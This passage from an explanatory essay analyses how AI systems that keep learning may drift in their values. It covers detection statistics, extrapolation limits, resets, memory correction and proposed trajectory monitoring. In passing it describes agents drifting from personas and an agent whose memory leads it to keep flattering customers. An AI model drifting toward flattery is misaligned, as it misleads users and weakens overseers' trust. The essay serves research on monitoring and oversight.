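The last column of the table gives the number of chains a researcher would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting the pull, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The calculation assumes the researcher knows the size of the random steps, measures candour exactly and looks only at where each chain ends.

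| Steps | Standard deviation, random walk | Standard deviation, 2% pull | Variance compared with random walk | Chains needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 84% | About 500 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 44% | About 27 |
| 200 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 13% | About 6 |

Recording every step hardly helps in the ten-step chains, where it reduces the number of chains needed from about 500 to 450. Measurement error has a much larger effect, raising the number to about 2,000 if the error in the final score is three times the size of a single step. Perez and colleagues had 100 chains of 50 steps for each combination of model and instruction, which is plenty by this standard. The retraining experiments usually have between one and ten chains per condition, and most of those chains are no longer than about ten steps.

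The chains also have to be independent. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026), copies of an agent that talked to each other changed their answers to a personality questionnaire, even on matters unrelated to the conversation. Five hundred agents in one simulated town therefore can't be counted as 500 independent chains.

A short experiment can do much better if it starts some chains away from the anchor. Suppose a researcher shifts the model's candour 1 point from it and leaves the reference data unchanged. After ten steps, a 2 percent pull brings the chains back by 0.18 points on average, while a random walk produces no average return. About 22 chains are enough to tell the two apart. Starting some chains above the anchor and others below it would also rule out a steady bias, which would move both groups in the same direction.

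This still wouldn't show where the chains end up. Closing 18 percent of a gap in ten steps is consistent with a pull that eventually closes the whole gap and with one that fades halfway. Telling these apart requires running long chains or extrapolating from short ones.

### Extrapolating from ten generations

Guo and colleagues extrapolated by fitting an exponential curve to the amount of change in each generation of their LLaMA chains. The decay rate was 0.18, so each generation's change is about 16 percent smaller than the one before, and the share of the total change still to come after n generations is e^(−0.18n). That share falls to 5 percent by generation 17, their estimate for 95 percent convergence, and to 1 percent by generation 26, roughly consistent with their other estimate of 25 to 30 generations. With quality filtering, the rate was 0.09, so 95 percent convergence would take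 about 34 generations.

Their published measurements only weakly support this curve. The table shows the average change per generation in two of these measurements: the match between meaning and sentence structure, and the share of verb forms that are regular.

| Generations | Match of meaning and structure | Regular verb forms | Size of change if the rate is 0.18 (first generation = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
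| 1 | +0.020 | +0.020 | 100% |
| 2–3 | +0.020 | +0.025 | 77% |
| 4–5 | −0.015 | +0.030 | 53% |
| 6–7 | −0.030 | +0.025 | 37% |
| 8–10 | −0.023 | +0.023 | 24% |

By the last three generations, the changes should have been about a quarter of their original size, but in both columns they were slightly larger than at the start. Guo and colleagues say only that the changes shrank from generation seven onwards, so the curve may describe the later part of the chain. But if the changes kept shrinking at that rate after generation ten, the match between meaning and structure would still fall from 0.31 to about 0.21. Guo and colleagues treat the generation-ten state as the attractor, partly because five chains with different random seeds all finished between 0.29 and 0.33. That agreement doesn't show that the chains had stopped changing, because chains that start together and change at the same speed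 will also agree at generation ten.

In the first column, the match rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over the first three generations. A researcher who stopped there and drew a straight line would have predicted a further rise to 0.61 at generation ten, when the match had actually fallen to about half that. Guo and colleagues had expected the rise and fall on theoretical grounds, because repeated learning should first make language more systematic and then, with no need to communicate, impoverish it. Without a theory like that, a researcher could not have predicted the fall from the first three points.

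Extrapolating to a deployed system also requires assuming that the learner, the amount of data and the method of selection stay the same, and that the value responds smoothly.

Short experiments can't be extrapolated to longer timescales if drift begins only after a threshold. Shao and colleagues' customer service agent behaved steadily for 60 rounds and then changed abruptly, so a 50-round experiment would have found no change to extrapolate. In Rath's simulation, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions and then sped up rather than slowing down. His stability index fell by 0.08 points per 50 interactions in the first hundred, and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400, though this acceleration reflects how he built the simulation.

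A shift can go unnoticed until the environment changes. Han and colleagues' agents became less likely to use the coding tool, but this hurt their performance only on hard problems, because they could solve easy ones without it.

A small amount of drift over a short history can support very different forecasts. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, 1.9 percent of GPT-4o's personas and 6.4 percent of Gemma's drifted by the stricter criterion, over histories of about six conversations. If this drift was a one-time initial adjustment, those percentages would not rise. If each conversation after the first two carried the same independent risk, 38 percent of GPT-4o's personas and 81 percent of Gemma's would have drifted after another 100 conversations.

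### Resets and the effective length of a chain

Developers often interrupt these chains. If a company updated its model every five hours and replaced it with one built on a fresh base every three months, each model would go through about 440 updates. A bias that existed only in the weights could build up over at most those 440 updates.

The quarterly replacement doesn't clear anything stored outside the weights. When Tallam restored an agent's original self-description but left its memories in place, 68 percent of the change in its style remained. Suppose a steady bias adds the same amount at every step, and a reset every N steps removes a share r of the accumulated total. The total just before each reset then levels off at N/r steps' worth of bias. If resets removed only 32 percent, the quarterly replacement would limit the drift to about 1,370 updates' worth instead of 440. Tallam's figure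 is only an illustration here, but his planned follow-up includes a condition that also clears the memories, which would show how much a full reset achieves.

Successive releases also form a slower chain if each model learns partly from its predecessor's text, as Grok 4.6 did. Each release is then one generation, so at four releases a year, ten generations take two and a half years. By that measure the retraining experiments aren't short, and they resemble this chain much more than they do Composer's five-hour loop.

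Memory systems can have their own resets. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose that an agent keep an untouched log of its raw experience alongside the notes it rewrites, and periodically correct the notes against the log. In their example, a user likes mildly spicy food, but after several rewrites the notes say he loves very spicy food, and the agent recommends ghost pepper wings. If each rewrite adds at most a fixed amount of error and the notes are corrected every N steps, the worst-case error is proportional to N, not to the total number of steps. At 103 memory changes a week, weekly correction reduces the worst case after a year from about 5,400 changes' worth of error to 103, plus whatever the correction misses.

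The proof's weak point is its assumption that this remainder stays small, and Lam and colleagues report no experiments. The assumption is reasonable for a food preference, because the log contains the user's own words, but less so for a value. If the log contains 100 customers who rewarded flattery, an agent that rereads it will probably conclude again that flattery works. Lam and colleagues also acknowledge that a strict check may reject real changes, such as a new address.

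Some systems may reset so often that they hardly form a chain. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) tracked word usage on Moltbook and on two platforms for people. Usage shifted about twice as much between periods on Moltbook as on the other two. Words spread and stayed common there without their meanings settling, perhaps because the agents' weights aren't updated on earlier posts. If so, two million agents posting for months would produce a lot of variation but very little accumulated drift.

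### Testing trajectories

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that developers should stop treating a test at release as a description of the system people will use, and should study whole trajectories, meaning the paths a system's behaviour takes as it learns. Their proposal works roughly as follows:

1. Before release, evaluators run many copies through long series of sessions. They can script the inputs, simulate users who react to the system, or let the system choose its own tasks.
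2. At regular intervals, they switch off learning and test each copy's abilities and tendencies.
3. They use these records to train a monitor that predicts, from a system's present state and the inputs it is about to receive, how it will behave later.
4. After release, the monitor looks for systems that are heading somewhere undesirable, or whose path has become hard to predict.

*MicroVerse* saves each character's identity at fixed intervals and after every revision, but uses only the fixed-interval records as its time series. A series of revisions would exaggerate the drift because it would contain many points from characters that change often and almost none from stable ones.

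Pacchiardi and colleagues describe chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially, as one of two possible obstacles to forecasting. If the difference between two copies of a system doubled every ten sessions, a difference too small to measure at the start would be about a thousand times larger after 100 sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 33 sessions.

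A system may also have several attractors, some of which the test runs never reach. One bad run proves that a bad attractor exists, but even many good runs can only put an upper limit on how often runs end badly. If 300 runs all end well, evaluators can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of similar runs would end badly, and 1 percent of a million users is 10,000 people. This limit holds only if the simulated users resemble the real ones and the runs last as long as real use.

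Long runs are becoming more practical for agents with memory. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* platform keeps agents running in a shared environment for weeks, long enough for compounding effects to appear. A loop like Composer's is much harder to test in advance, because each update depends on the reactions of real users.

The best trajectory data for Composer may come from its deployment. If Cursor kept every version and ran the same value tests on each, one year would produce a chain of 1,750 steps. That chain alone would be long enough to distinguish a 2 percent pull from a random walk, provided the rewards and users stayed much the same.

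The proposal doesn't cover new releases, so a developer would have to repeat the test runs for every new model, preferably starting from memories that users built up with the old one.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest designing systems that are easier to predict. One option is to stop a system from accumulating experience beyond the point where forecasts are reliable. A developer whose test runs covered 200 updates could pause or reset the system after 200. At Composer's pace, that would be about every six weeks.
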